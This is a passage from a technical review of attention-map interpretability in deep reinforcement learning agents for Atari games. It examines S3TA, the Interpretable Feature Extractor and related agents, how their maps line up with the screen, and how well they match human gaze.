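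The summed agents can still get some information about position. A cell whose receptive field contains both the ball and a wall can encode the distance between them. The attention module also has to pad the grid's edges to return one weight per cell, so cells near the border can get different weights from cells in the middle. This may be how the summed agents still scored more than 500 points in Breakout.

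DARQN sums over the grid, and its soft version scored only 11 in Breakout. The memoryless copy sums in the same way but scored 601, just below the baseline's 618, so summing can't be the whole explanation for DARQN's failure. DARQN's memory, learning algorithm and shorter training (a tenth as many steps) all look like better candidates.

Nikulin and colleagues mention a remedy, attaching fixed position signals to the feature vectors before summing, but they didn't try it.

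### Attention after earlier layers

Another way to get small receptive fields is to leave the encoder unchanged and put the attention module after its first layer. That layer outputs a 20 × 20 grid, and each cell's receptive field is only 8 pixels wide. The later layers shrink the grid as usual, so nothing has to be summed. This agent scored 7,468 in Beam Rider, 640 in Breakout and 4,976 in Enduro, about the same as the Sparse version.

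The maps, however, were less coherent than the Sparse version's, even though the patches were small and the agent played well. This is fairly good evidence that blur isn't the only thing that makes maps hard to read. Nikulin and colleagues don't explain the result. A plausible reason is that an 8-pixel window often contains only an edge or a fragment of a figure, so the features at that stage can't distinguish an enemy from scenery. Two more convolutions then process whatever the attention lets through, and they may ignore much of it.

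With a module after each of the three layers, the scores again held up in most games, and the combined maps were very blurry. Part of the blur must come from the program adding the three maps together, since a sum that includes 36-pixel squares looks coarse however fine the other two maps are. The result is mildly discouraging for Yang and colleagues' suggestion of combining grids of several resolutions to get smaller masks, but drawing the three maps separately would have been a better test.

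Both verdicts on the maps rest on looking at pictures. The code page lists gaze results only for the main networks.

### Comparing the maps with human gaze

For those networks, Nikulin and colleagues measured how well the maps matched the eye movements of human players. The recordings come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a dataset that grew to 117 hours of play by four amateurs in 20 games. Nikulin and colleagues used an earlier release with 44 hours and 16 games, which didn't include Beam Rider. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames a second if the player held the key down. The eye tracker's average error was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, or about 1.4 columns or 2.9 rows of the original Atari screen, which is negligible compared with a receptive field of 69 columns by 90 rows.

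Nikulin and colleagues fed the recorded frames to each agent and pooled the fixations (the points where the eyes rested) from the eight screen images behind each input. They report three measures:

- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the measure that Mousavi and colleagues applied to clicks. Here it averages the rescaled map's values at the fixations, and a random map again scores 0.
- Shuffled AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the map is brighter at a fixation from the current frame than at one taken from another frame. Chance is 0.5. A map that is always bright in the middle gains nothing, because fixations from other frames are mostly in the middle too.
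- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the map, treated as a probability distribution, is from the distribution of fixations. Lower is better.

| Game | NSS, Sparse | NSS, Sparse summed | NSS, Dense | Shuffled AUC, Sparse | Shuffled AUC, Sparse summed | Shuffled AUC, Dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
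| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 1.57 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

On NSS, Dense beats the summed Sparse version in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, but scores below zero in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The split is the same on KL divergence. On shuffled AUC, Dense also wins in Ms. Pac-Man and loses only in Space Invaders.

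Nikulin and colleagues' own figures show some models doing worse than random, although they write that all the models did better. Two NSS values are negative, and three AUC values are below 0.5: both Sparse versions in Seaquest and Dense in Space Invaders. Dense also varied the most between seeds. Its NSS in Space Invaders was −0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so some seeds may well have been above zero. Dense's clearest win was in Seaquest, where it scored 0.80 ± 0.27 against 0.29 ± 0.07.

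The disagreement over Ms. Pac-Man probably has something to do with the bright centre that the drawing method produces. From the window sizes alone, a Sparse agent with completely equal weights would get an NSS of about 1.6 whenever the fixations were spread evenly over the central 36 × 36 pixels. That is roughly what the Sparse version scored in Enduro, where its shuffled AUC was barely above chance. The Dense version's small fields overlap much less towards the centre, so it doesn't get this bonus. (In Space Invaders the Sparse version's AUC was 0.66, so its map must have followed the players' eyes to some extent.)

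In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) found that a fixed blob in the middle of the screen matched predicted gaze almost as well as maps they derived from agents' play. On a scale where random attention scores 1, the blob averaged 2.92 over six games and the agent-derived maps averaged 3.25. In Enduro, the blob scored 5.05, higher than even the maps derived from human play, which scored 3.36.

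The example images from Breakout support sharp maps better than the averages do. The Dense agent's attention settles on the end of a tunnel through the bricks as soon as the tunnel is complete, whereas the Sparse agent's attention stays on the upper part of the screen even after the ball has left. A coarse map can still be informative when it changes at the right moment. In an example from Seaquest, a bright patch of attention appears in the bottom left corner of the Sparse agent's map as a target enters from the left edge, with only a few pixels visible. The agent then turns left and shoots. The patch is much too large to pick out the target, so only its timing connects it to the target. The same agent's attention doesn't follow the targets at the top of the screen.

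### Is human gaze a fair yardstick?

There is some reason to expect good agents to look where people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps of PPO agents with gaze predicted by a network they had trained on the Atari-HEAD recordings. The agents had no attention layer. To make a map, the researchers blurred one small area of the image at a time and measured how much this changed the values the agent computes just before choosing an action.

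The correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. Agreement with gaze rose with the game score during training (a correlation of 0.81). This is less impressive than it sounds, because many things rise during training, but agreement with a simple map of colour, orientation and brightness didn't rise with the score. Across several other learning algorithms, higher scores also tended to go with closer agreement with human gaze (a correlation of 0.63).

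The attention agents don't follow this pattern. Of the five attention networks in the gaze comparison, Sparse had the highest Breakout score and the lowest NSS, while Dense had the highest NSS and the second-lowest score. Even for agents without attention layers, agreement with people doesn't guarantee good play. Guo and colleagues found that in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, agents agreed with people more than usual just before losing a life. In one of their examples, the agent attends to the ghost, as a person would, and then runs into it.

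Gaze also leaves out much of what people use, since a player can remember where something is or notice it from the corner of the eye. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict the recorded players' actions in 20 games. Hiding everything more than about 6 degrees from the point of gaze removed 35–44% of the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action. Leaving out the gaze maps while keeping the whole screen removed only 2–3%. These figures don't measure human vision directly, because a network may exploit details the player never noticed. But an agent that attends to something outside the player's gaze isn't necessarily attending to the wrong thing.

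Guo and colleagues show a Seaquest frame in which the person watches an approaching enemy, while agents trained to value distant rewards attend to the oxygen gauge. The Dense agent in the free-lunch experiment also attends to the gauge, and the submarine rises when the oxygen runs low. This behaviour is among the easiest to understand in any of these maps, yet NSS penalises it whenever the player is looking elsewhere. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer KL divergence, which mainly penalises an agent for missing what people looked at.

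In the 2025 study, Krauss and Yairi also gave agents only the parts of the screen where people were predicted to look. These agents saw 16% of the grid cells and scored 0.52, on a scale where random play is 0 and an unrestricted agent is 1. Agents with masks of the same average strength, learned from human actions instead of gaze, scored 1.10, which wasn't significantly different from the unrestricted agent. Removing features is harsher than giving them less weight, but an attention map that matched human gaze perfectly would still probably not be the best one for an agent.

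The human players averaged 52,774 points in fifteen minutes of Seaquest, compared with 2,440 for the Sparse agent, so many of the test frames must come from stages the agent never reached. When Guo and colleagues tested PPO agents on such frames, agreement fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge but rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, so it is hard to say which way such frames bias the free-lunch results.

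Averaging over time can also hide differences in the order in which agents and humans look at things. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that chooses where to look as well as how to act. Its averaged gaze map resembled the human one in the early part of the game, but it looked at things in a different order and regularly missed approaching enemies. Nikulin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by scoring each frame separately before averaging.

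*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that uses human judgement as a training target by penalising an agent for differences between its FLS map and a person's visual explanation of what matters. Computing the map at every training step takes little work because it uses a transposed convolution. Errors in drawing the map then affect what the agent learns. If the drawing makes the centre too bright, the penalty will train the agent to lower the weights there, even if it was not paying too much attention to the centre.

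## S3TA: attention maps on 57 games

A DeepMind agent from the same year uses the position signals that Nikulin and colleagues suggested but didn't try. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained it on 57 Atari games and examined its attention maps at length in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. The agent is usually called S3TA, short for soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention, which Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) spell out in a follow-up on photographs, *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*.

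S3TA also has a much finer grid than DARQN or Region-Sensitive Rainbow, and the grid lines up well with the screen. If its maps are still hard to read, the way a program stretches them is not the main reason.

### From image to action

The agent receives one colour image at a time, at the full 210 × 160 pixels. It repeats each chosen action for four screens, so it handles about 15 images a second. Each image goes through these steps:

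1. Two convolutions, with windows of 8 and 4 pixels and strides of 4 and 2, produce a grid 27 cells high and 20 wide. (The paper's main text mentions three layers, but its appendix lists two.)
2. A convolutional LSTM, a memory with a separate state for every grid cell, combines the new grid with what it has kept from earlier images. It outputs 128 numbers per cell.
3. The agent splits these into 8 "key" numbers, which help to decide where attention goes, and 120 "value" numbers, which hold the content to pass on. To both it appends the same 64 numbers describing the cell's position.
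4. A second LSTM, the controller, holds a memory that has no grid. A small network turns the controller's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each.
5. To score a cell against a query, the agent multiplies each of the query's 72 numbers by the matching key or position number and adds the products. A softmax over all 540 cells turns the scores into an attention map.
6. The agent multiplies each cell's 184 value and position numbers by the cell's weight and adds up the results over the grid. The sum is the answer to that query.
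7. The controller receives the four answers, along with the queries, the last action and the last reward. From its output, the agent picks an action and estimates how well the game is going.

An attention head consists of a query, its map and its answer. There are four heads, so each step produces four maps over the same grid. From the screen, the controller receives only the four answers, which total 736 numbers, in place of the 64,800 value numbers on the grid.

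The queries come from the controller's previous state, so they don't depend on the current image. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention. The map still depends on the image through the keys.

### Keeping position through the sum

The 64 position numbers are products of waves running down and across the grid. One of them, for row i and column j, has the form

cos(πui/27) × cos(πvj/20),

where u and v set how fast the waves vary. Others use sines. With four frequencies of each kind there are eight waves per axis, and 8 × 8 combinations.

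A simplified case with only the horizontal wave shows how position information survives summing. At the lowest frequency, cos(πj/20) falls from 1 in column 0 to 0 in column 10 and about −0.99 in column 19. If all the attention is on one cell, the answer contains that cell's cosine value, and the controller can infer the column. If a ball straddles columns 9 and 10 with half the weight on each, the answer contains their average, 0.078, which is almost exactly the cosine at column 9.5. The agent can therefore still infer position when attention is split between neighbouring cells, even if a viewer sees two patches.

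Two separate objects are harder. With equal weights on columns 4 and 16, the average is 0, the same as for one object in column 10. At twice the frequency, the pair averages 0.31, while the single object gives −1. The agent can also use a separate head for each object.

Mott and colleagues didn't train a version without the position numbers, so how much those numbers contribute to the scores is unknown. The numbers identify only the cell, so finer detail, such as where the ball lies within the cell's receptive field, has to come from the feature vector.

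### How well it plays

Mott and colleagues report human-normalised scores, where random play scores 0% and a reference human scores 100%. Their two comparison agents have a deeper convolutional encoder and no attention, and one also has an LSTM.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attention | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| No attention, with LSTM | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |
| S3TA | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |

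S3TA's reported median and mean match the paper's individual game scores only if one game with a score near zero is left out. With all 57 games included, the median is 401.1% and the mean is about 1,620%, which hardly changes the comparison. S3TA and the agent without attention or an LSTM were more evenly matched than their averages suggest, as each scored higher in 26 games and they tied in 5. The LSTM agent's low median is probably due to failed training, since it scored 2% in Pong, where the other two agents reached 118%.

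S3TA scored far lower in some games than the agent without attention, with 12% against 5,885% in Chopper Command and 2% against 152% in Battle Zone. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer asked why S3TA couldn't at least match the other agents by spreading its attention evenly. Mott and colleagues explain in their published reply that spreading attention evenly averages the whole grid and so blurs local information. They add that an agent may already have to be attending to the right place before it can learn which object earned a reward. In these games, the agent may lose information in the summing step rather than in the convolutions.

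To test the top-down queries, Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games. One used the same learned queries at every step. The other had no queries and computed each cell's weight from the length of its key vector.

| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | Key length only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
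| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The paper describes significant drops in six of the seven games, but top-down queries clearly helped in only five. All three agents did equally well in Enduro, and fixed queries did far better in Seaquest. Mott and colleagues attribute the Seaquest result to the regular pattern in which enemies appear. This explanation is doubtful, because S3TA scored 546.5% in Seaquest in the main results, nineteen times its score here. Longer training or luck could account for much of the gap.

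A reviewer objected that the comparison doesn't separate two properties of top-down queries, which reflect the state of the whole game and change over time. Mott and colleagues replied that attention in the two variants can also change over time, through the convolutional LSTM. This LSTM can carry information only between nearby cells of the grid, whereas the controller's queries reach every cell at once.

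### How the grid lines up with the screen

The alignment figures below are calculated from the window sizes and strides, not measured by Mott and colleagues.

With the usual padding, the two convolutions give a grid of 27 × 20 cells. This padding divides the added zeros as evenly as possible between opposite edges, with any extra row or column at the bottom or right. Without padding, the grid would be 24 × 18. After the two convolutions, each cell has a receptive field of 20 × 20 pixels, and neighbouring fields start 8 pixels apart.

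Horizontally, the receptive field of column m is centred 8m + 4 pixels from the left edge. Stretching the map's 20 columns over 160 pixels makes each column 8 pixels wide and also centres it at 8m + 4, so the map is not displaced horizontally, even though neighbouring fields share 12 of their 20 pixel columns.

The vertical fit is slightly off because 27 rows with a stride of 8 would cover 216 pixels rather than 210. The field of row m is centred at 8m + 3, while its stretched patch is centred at about 7.78m + 3.89.

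| Grid row | True centre | Drawn centre | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (top) | 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 too low |
| 4 | 35 | 35.0 | none |
| 13 (middle) | 107 | 105.0 | 2.0 too high |
| 24 | 195 | 190.6 | 4.4 too high |
| 26 (bottom) | 211 | 206.1 | 4.9 too high |

Distances are in pixels from the top of the screen. The largest error is about 5 pixels out of 210, compared with the equivalent of 30 for a stretched map from the DQN encoder. Drawing each cell as an 8 × 8 pixel square and trimming the six extra rows from the bottom would reduce the error to 1 pixel everywhere.

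The entry for the bottom row is slightly misleading because the true centre of that row's receptive field lies below the screen. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that a border cell's field includes padding. Only 9 of the 20 pixel rows in a bottom cell's field contain any picture, and the middle of those 9 is less than a pixel from the drawn centre. Measured the same way, the drawn centres of the outermost columns are 3 pixels off.

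The paper says that the program blended each map with the original image, but not how it enlarged the map. Uniform stretching is therefore also an assumption, and smoothing could have made the patches look larger or merged neighbouring ones. Pham and Cangelosi later complained that S3TA's maps are hard to read and are shifted in different directions in different heads. Stretching, however, would shift the maps of all four heads the same way at any given place.

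Blur is also smaller than in the earlier agents, at least after the convolutions. Each field of 20 × 20 pixels covers 1.2% of the screen, compared with 18% for the DQN encoder. But away from the edges, a pixel still lies in two or three fields along each axis, so a small object can appear in four to nine cells. For photographs, Zoran and colleagues reduced the strides further in a standard image network, enlarging its final grid from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 to make the spatial side of attention more pronounced.

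### Evidence that moves between cells

The convolutional LSTM makes the location less certain because a cell's next state depends on the inputs and past states of its local neighbours (*Convolutional LSTM Network*, 2015). In S3TA, the neighbourhood is a block of 3 × 3 cells.

Within a single step, this widens the area that can affect a cell from 20 to 36 pixels on a side. The cell also receives its neighbours' previous outputs, which depended on their own neighbours, so an image from one step ago can affect it from an area 52 pixels wide, and one from two steps ago from an area 68 pixels wide. Each further step back adds 8 pixels on either side, so information could cross the whole screen in a little over a second of play.

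The position numbers don't record this movement, because the agent attaches them after the convolutional LSTM. Suppose the memory has carried evidence of an enemy two cells to the left. A head that attends to this evidence highlights a patch 16 pixels from where the enemy was, and the answer contains the position of that patch. The controller can still play well if the offset is consistent, because it can learn to correct for it. Training rewards good actions whether or not features stay above their objects.

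An offset could even be useful. A network might store a moving bullet's features in the cell that the bullet is about to enter, and the attention patch would then appear ahead of the bullet. Mott and colleagues don't measure how far the encoder shifts information from its position in the image, so it is an open question whether trained agents do this. Most of the maps they describe show attention on recognisable things, such as the player, enemies and the score, so large offsets are probably not typical, though offsets of a cell or two would be harder to notice.

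The padding and window sizes can therefore centre each patch on the convolutions' receptive field, but they can't determine when or where the evidence in that cell first appeared.

### Three tests of the maps

In Seaquest, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the images at the start of the game, coming from the left, which never happens during training. The fish was only in the images, not in the game itself. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. When the fish didn't disappear, the agent turned back and fired again. One NeurIPS reviewer found this test "extremely convincing".

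This experiment is good evidence that the pixels influence both attention and action, and that the agent hasn't just memorised when enemies arrive. It is weaker evidence about location, because the paper doesn't give the distance between the bright patch and the fish, and a patch one cell off would have looked much the same. The same method could measure that distance if someone pasted the fish at many places and recorded how far the nearest bright patch was from each.

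In a second test, Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with blur-based saliency maps, like those Guo and colleagues made for PPO agents. They ran the agent for more than 200 images, then blurred only the last one. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, blurring the area around the player's character had the most effect on the choice of action, and one attention head was bright in the same area. The areas where blurring changed the estimate of future reward matched those highlighted by another head, further ahead along the maze.

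This is the best evidence that S3TA's patches are in roughly the right place, because the researchers choose which pixels to blur and the saliency map doesn't depend on the attention grid. If every patch had been drawn 30 pixels off, the two maps wouldn't have matched. But the researchers compared the maps by eye, and the printed example comes from one game. Blurring only the last image also can't reveal information from earlier images, which is the information that has had time to move across the grid.

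The third test concerns the dark parts of the map. Cells that look black can still matter together if there are enough of them. If one cell had a weight of 0.1 and 500 others had 0.0018 each, the faint cells would supply 90% of the answer. Mott and colleagues found that some heads are sharply peaked and others more diffuse, so this needed checking.

They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one and had the trained agent play with the resulting maps. Averaged over 15 runs for each setting, its scores relative to normal play were 88% (± 11) in Breakout, 89% (± 13) in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% (± 12) in Space Invaders and 116% (± 29) in Seaquest. They conclude that performance doesn't degrade. The results are consistent with unchanged play, but also with a loss of ten or twenty per cent in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

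The agent evidently doesn't rely mainly on the faint cells. But this test, like the inversion test, changes weights on the grid, so it can't show whether the patches are in the right place on the screen.

### Trip-wires and attention to empty screen

Some of S3TA's attention patches fall on empty screen because the agent is using the location itself. Each query has 72 numbers, of which 8 multiply the key and 64 multiply the position numbers. If the 64 are all zero, the query can match an enemy anywhere on the screen, and the answer contains the enemy's location. If the 8 are all zero, the query selects a location, and the answer contains what is there. Most queries can combine the two, for example to match enemies only in the top left corner.

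Mott and colleagues found that agents often use such queries to set up "trip-wires". In Space Invaders, two patches of attention follow the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crosses one of them, the ship moves the other way. In Breakout, attention first spreads over the area around the ball and then narrows to a spot on its path. When the ball reaches that spot, the paddle moves towards it. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention also runs along empty corridors that the player might take next.

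A viewer who expects every patch to sit on an object would mistake a trip-wire for displacement, because both can appear as a patch of bare background beside a bullet. If the patch is a trip-wire, moving it onto the bullet would make the map worse by hiding that the agent is waiting for something to arrive.

Mott and colleagues coloured the maps to show which part of the query contributes more to each cell's score. Cells are red where the content part ("what") contributes more, blue where the position part ("where") does, and white where they contribute equally. In Enduro, one head scans the horizon, and its map turns redder when it starts to track a car. A second head, mostly blue, stays on the road just ahead of the player's car. A third, mostly red, follows the player's car and the score.

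In the published maps, a change of colour within one map is more informative than the colour itself. The colour depends on the difference between the two parts of the score, and full red or blue means a difference of at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Adding 3 to the content part of every cell would turn an evenly balanced patch fully red without changing the attention weights, because softmax depends only on differences between cells. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing the two parts would remove this ambiguity.

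Empty parts of the screen can also be bright for less interesting reasons. Lovering (2019), describing a rebuild of the agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, points out that each query has its own softmax, so each map adds up to one. Even when nothing on the screen is useful to a head, its weight must still fall somewhere. The queries also come from the previous step, so a bright patch placed purely by position can trail a moving ship by a step, whereas a content query can pick out the ship in the current image.

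The trip-wire interpretation is based on watching the agent play, and Mott and colleagues didn't test it as they tested attention to the fish. One way to test it would be to paste a bullet onto the patch in some games and just beside it in others. If the patch is a trip-wire, the ship should dodge mainly when the bullet is on the patch.

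## The Interpretable Feature Extractor: attention without overlapping windows

Pham and Cangelosi make the strongest claim against the encoder, that its overlapping windows are why people can't read the attention maps of agents such as S3TA, even in games those agents play well. Their remedy, the Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE), computes attention before any windows overlap. They trained it on 57 Atari games and report clear, accurate maps in all of them.

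Pham and Cangelosi cite neither Yang and colleagues, who had already addressed the same problem, nor Nikulin and colleagues, who had listed how nine earlier systems produced their maps.

### One encoder for the map and another for the agent

The IFE has two encoders with an attention layer between them. It works as follows:

1. A stack of four grey 84 × 84 frames goes through a convolution with 3-pixel windows and a stride of 3, which gives a 28 × 28 grid.
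2. A convolution with 2-pixel windows and a stride of 2 reduces this to 14 × 14. Each grid cell now has a receptive field of 6 × 6 pixels, and no two fields share a pixel.
3. Two small layers turn each cell's feature vector into a score, one cell at a time. A softmax over all 196 cells turns the scores into weights.
4. The agent multiplies each feature vector by its weight and leaves it in its place on the grid.
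5. An ordinary encoder with overlapping windows and pooling processes the weighted grid, and its output goes to the layers that choose the action.

The rest of the agent is a faster version of Rainbow. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) gave Rainbow a larger, deeper encoder and reached a similar median score with a twentieth of the training data. Pham and Cangelosi keep most of that encoder for step 5.

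### No displacement, but still some splitting

Column m of the grid has a receptive field covering pixels 6m to 6m + 5. Stretching the 14 columns over 84 pixels makes each one 6 pixels wide, so column m is drawn over exactly those pixels. The displacement is therefore zero across the whole window, not just at its centre.

There is also less blur, because a patch covers 36 pixels of the small image, compared with 1,296 for a receptive field in the DQN encoder. Each patch corresponds to about 15 rows by 11 columns of the original screen.

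An object can still be split, because it can lie across a border between cells. A figure 8 columns wide and 10 rows high on the original screen becomes roughly 4 × 4 pixels in the small image. Along each axis, it fits inside one cell at three of the six possible alignments with the grid. If all alignments are equally likely, the figure falls in one cell a quarter of the time, in two cells half the time and in four cells the remaining quarter. The splitting is much milder than in the DQN encoder, where an object in the middle of the screen lies in at least 16 cells. The split patches also touch each other and cover the object itself, so a viewer would probably see one object with a ragged outline.

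The disadvantage is that the windows cut objects into pieces. With a window L and a stride S, any object up to L − S + 1 pixels wide fits entirely inside at least one window, as long as it is away from the edges of the picture. This limit is 29 pixels for the DQN encoder and 1 pixel for the IFE. The attention layer therefore often scores half a car or the corner of a ghost, and the later encoder can put the pieces together only after the weighting.

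The reported clarity of the IFE's maps is a little surprising, given how small its windows are. When Nikulin and colleagues put attention after the first layer of the standard encoder, where the windows are 8 pixels wide, the maps were less coherent than with attention at the end. If the IFE's maps are clear with even smaller windows, small windows alone can't explain that result. The IFE's softmax may be part of the difference, since raising one cell's weight in Nikulin and colleagues' agent didn't lower the others'.

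### Attention that depends only on appearance

The IFE scores each cell from that cell's feature vector alone, so the score depends only on 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 grey values. The first encoder has no padding, position numbers or memory that could make the score depend on the cell's place or history. Other cells affect a cell's attention weight only through the softmax total, which scales all the weights by the same factor.

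Identical patches therefore get identical weights. If two enemies in Space Invaders look the same and line up with the grid in the same way, the map shows them as equally important, even if only one is directly above the player's ship. All patches of plain black background also get the same weight, so the map can't single out one empty spot. An IFE agent may still wait for a bullet to reach a particular place, as S3TA seems to do with its trip-wires, but the later encoder would have to handle this, and the map wouldn't show it.

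So the Interpretable Feature Extractor's maps may be easy to read partly because they can highlight only visible things. S3TA's position queries and memory let it attend to empty parts of the screen, which is harder to interpret but may be closer to how the agent chooses its action. Comparing the two agents' maps does not separate the effect of this difference from the effect of overlap.

Pham and Cangelosi report clear maps "regardless of the scoring performance", which they count in the method's favour. But if the maps are equally clear whether the agent plays well or badly, their clarity is weak evidence that they explain its play.

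Their transfer experiment raises the same question. They trained one agent on Krull and ran it on Hero, trained another on Hero and ran it on Krull, and found that the attention partly carried over. They conclude that the map stays reliable when the screen is unfamiliar. But one would also expect this result if the attention layer had learned which small patterns look like figures and which look like background, because such a layer would produce a sensible-looking map even in a game the agent had never learned to play.

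### Evidence from pictures

Pham and Cangelosi judged all the maps by eye. They note that interpretability has no standard benchmark and say they can "intuitively claim" that the maps are clear and accurate. They didn't measure the distance between patches and objects or test whether people could use the maps to predict or explain what the agent did.

The paper's most informative comparison is between the IFE and the same agent with overlapping convolutions before the attention layer, using five successive inputs from Pong and five from Enduro. With overlap, the attention is smeared and shifted, and several patches surround a single object. Without it, the patches sit on the ball and the cars, with trails that come from the frame stack. Both agents use the same attention layer and learning algorithm, so the convolutions are the obvious explanation, though two games aren't enough to rule out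 differences between training runs.

The two versions may differ in more than overlap. The paper doesn't give the window sizes of the overlapping version. Keeping a 14 × 14 grid while adding overlap would require a receptive field wider than 6 pixels, and a wider field blurs the map more even if the program draws every patch in the right place.

Calling the shifts "random" also doesn't fit the displacement formula. For a given encoder, each cell's centre is displaced by a fixed amount, so the error changes only when attention moves to another cell. Redrawing the overlapping agent's maps with every patch at the centre of its receptive field would show how much of the problem is a drawing error. This needs no new training if the trained agent is still available.

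The comparison with S3TA is weaker because the agents differ in so many ways. S3TA has colour input at full resolution, a memory before the attention layer, position queries and four attention heads. Pham and Cangelosi didn't retrain it, partly because its code wasn't public (although Lovering had rebuilt it in 2019), and used the published videos instead. They report the following:

- In Space Invaders, the patches for the enemies are too far up and to the left in head 2, and too far down and to the left in head 4.
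- In River Raid, the patch for a fuel tank is too far left in head 2, while head 3 has several patches around the same tank.
- In Atlantis and James Bond, one head in each game has attention that they can't connect to anything on the screen.

They also object that the player's character appears in head 3 in Space Invaders but in head 1 in River Raid. This isn't much of a problem, because Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, and nothing in the training ties a head's number to a particular role. Having to look at four maps instead of one is a fairer complaint.

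Pham and Cangelosi name four games in which S3TA's maps are hard to understand even though its human-normalised score is above 10%. They attribute this to a "severe spatial problem" in the encoder. The scores Mott and colleagues published for these games vary widely.

| Game | S3TA | No attention | No attention, with LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing | 743.6% | 832.5% | 25.2% |
| Crazy Climber | 643.9% | 560.7% | 5.6% |
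| Ice Hockey | 64.1% | 241.0% | 302.2% |
| Chopper Command | 12.3% | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% |

S3TA barely learned Chopper Command, while agents without attention scored hundreds of times higher, so the map may be unreadable because the agent never learned what to attend to. That makes the game poor evidence, and Ice Hockey is doubtful for the same reason. Boxing and Crazy Climber are better cases, since S3TA scored more than six times the human reference in both.

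The IFE provides some evidence that poor learning can spoil a map. Pham and Cangelosi report as a limitation that the agent sometimes got stuck doing nothing, which left the screen static and the attention blurred. They had to run several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge to get around this. The IFE has no overlap before its attention layer, so overlap can't have blurred those maps. The blurring is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the maps are clear however well the agent scores.

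Pham and Cangelosi also built the IFE into A3C-LSTM, which uses a different learning algorithm, takes one frame per input and has a memory after the attention layer. They show clear maps from eight games, including all four in the table, so the clarity evidently doesn't depend on Rainbow or on stacking frames. They don't report scores for this version.

Measuring the accuracy of the maps wouldn't be very difficult. Software can read the positions of objects from an Atari game's memory, so a researcher could compute how far each bright patch is from the nearest object over thousands of frames. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related way to quantify attention. Its "h-profile" combines many saliency maps into a summary of how much attention each part of the input gets, so researchers can follow changes during training. This could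 show whether an agent gives more weight to enemies or to the score, but it would need accurate maps.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the IFE's results. *TRAIL at IJCNN25* (Pekarek Rosin, 2025), a short announcement of Pham's conference talk, mentions an advantage over Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses gradients to weight an encoder's grid. The IFE paper contains no such comparison.

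### Why S3TA's heads shift in different directions

A drawing error can't account for the Space Invaders maps. It would shift all of S3TA's heads the same way, but the reported patches are too high in one head and too low in the other. The patches are also too far left in both heads, and stretching this grid evenly causes no horizontal error.

Overlap can produce this pattern in another way. A small object can appear in up to nine of S3TA's cells, and a head can put its weight on any of them. For example, a mark at column 84 of the screen appears in cells whose patches are centred at columns 76, 84 and 92.

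Different heads may well score different cells highest, because they all use the same eight key numbers but each head's query weights them differently. Suppose one key number is highest when an enemy is in the lower right of a cell's window, and another when the enemy is in the upper right. A head that relies on the first number will give higher scores to cells centred above and to the left of the enemy, while a head that relies on the second will give higher scores to cells centred below and to the left. These are the two shifts that Pham and Cangelosi describe.

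On this account, the Interpretable Feature Extractor paper correctly claims that overlap matters but gives the wrong explanation for its effect. The encoder makes several cells available for each object, and training determines which of them an attention head uses. Drawing each patch at the centre of its receptive field wouldn't help, because the patches are already close to those centres.

S3TA's convolutional memory is another possible cause. It can carry evidence from cell to cell, and different channels can carry it in different directions, so heads that rely on different channels could have different offsets. Space Invaders offers a simple test because its enemies march to one side of the screen and then back. If the patches lag behind because of the memory, they should change sides soon after the enemies turn around, whereas they should stay on the same side if each head has learned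 to prefer a certain cell. The published videos might be enough for a rough check.

Position queries could also place attention next to an object or where one is about to arrive. A still picture doesn't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

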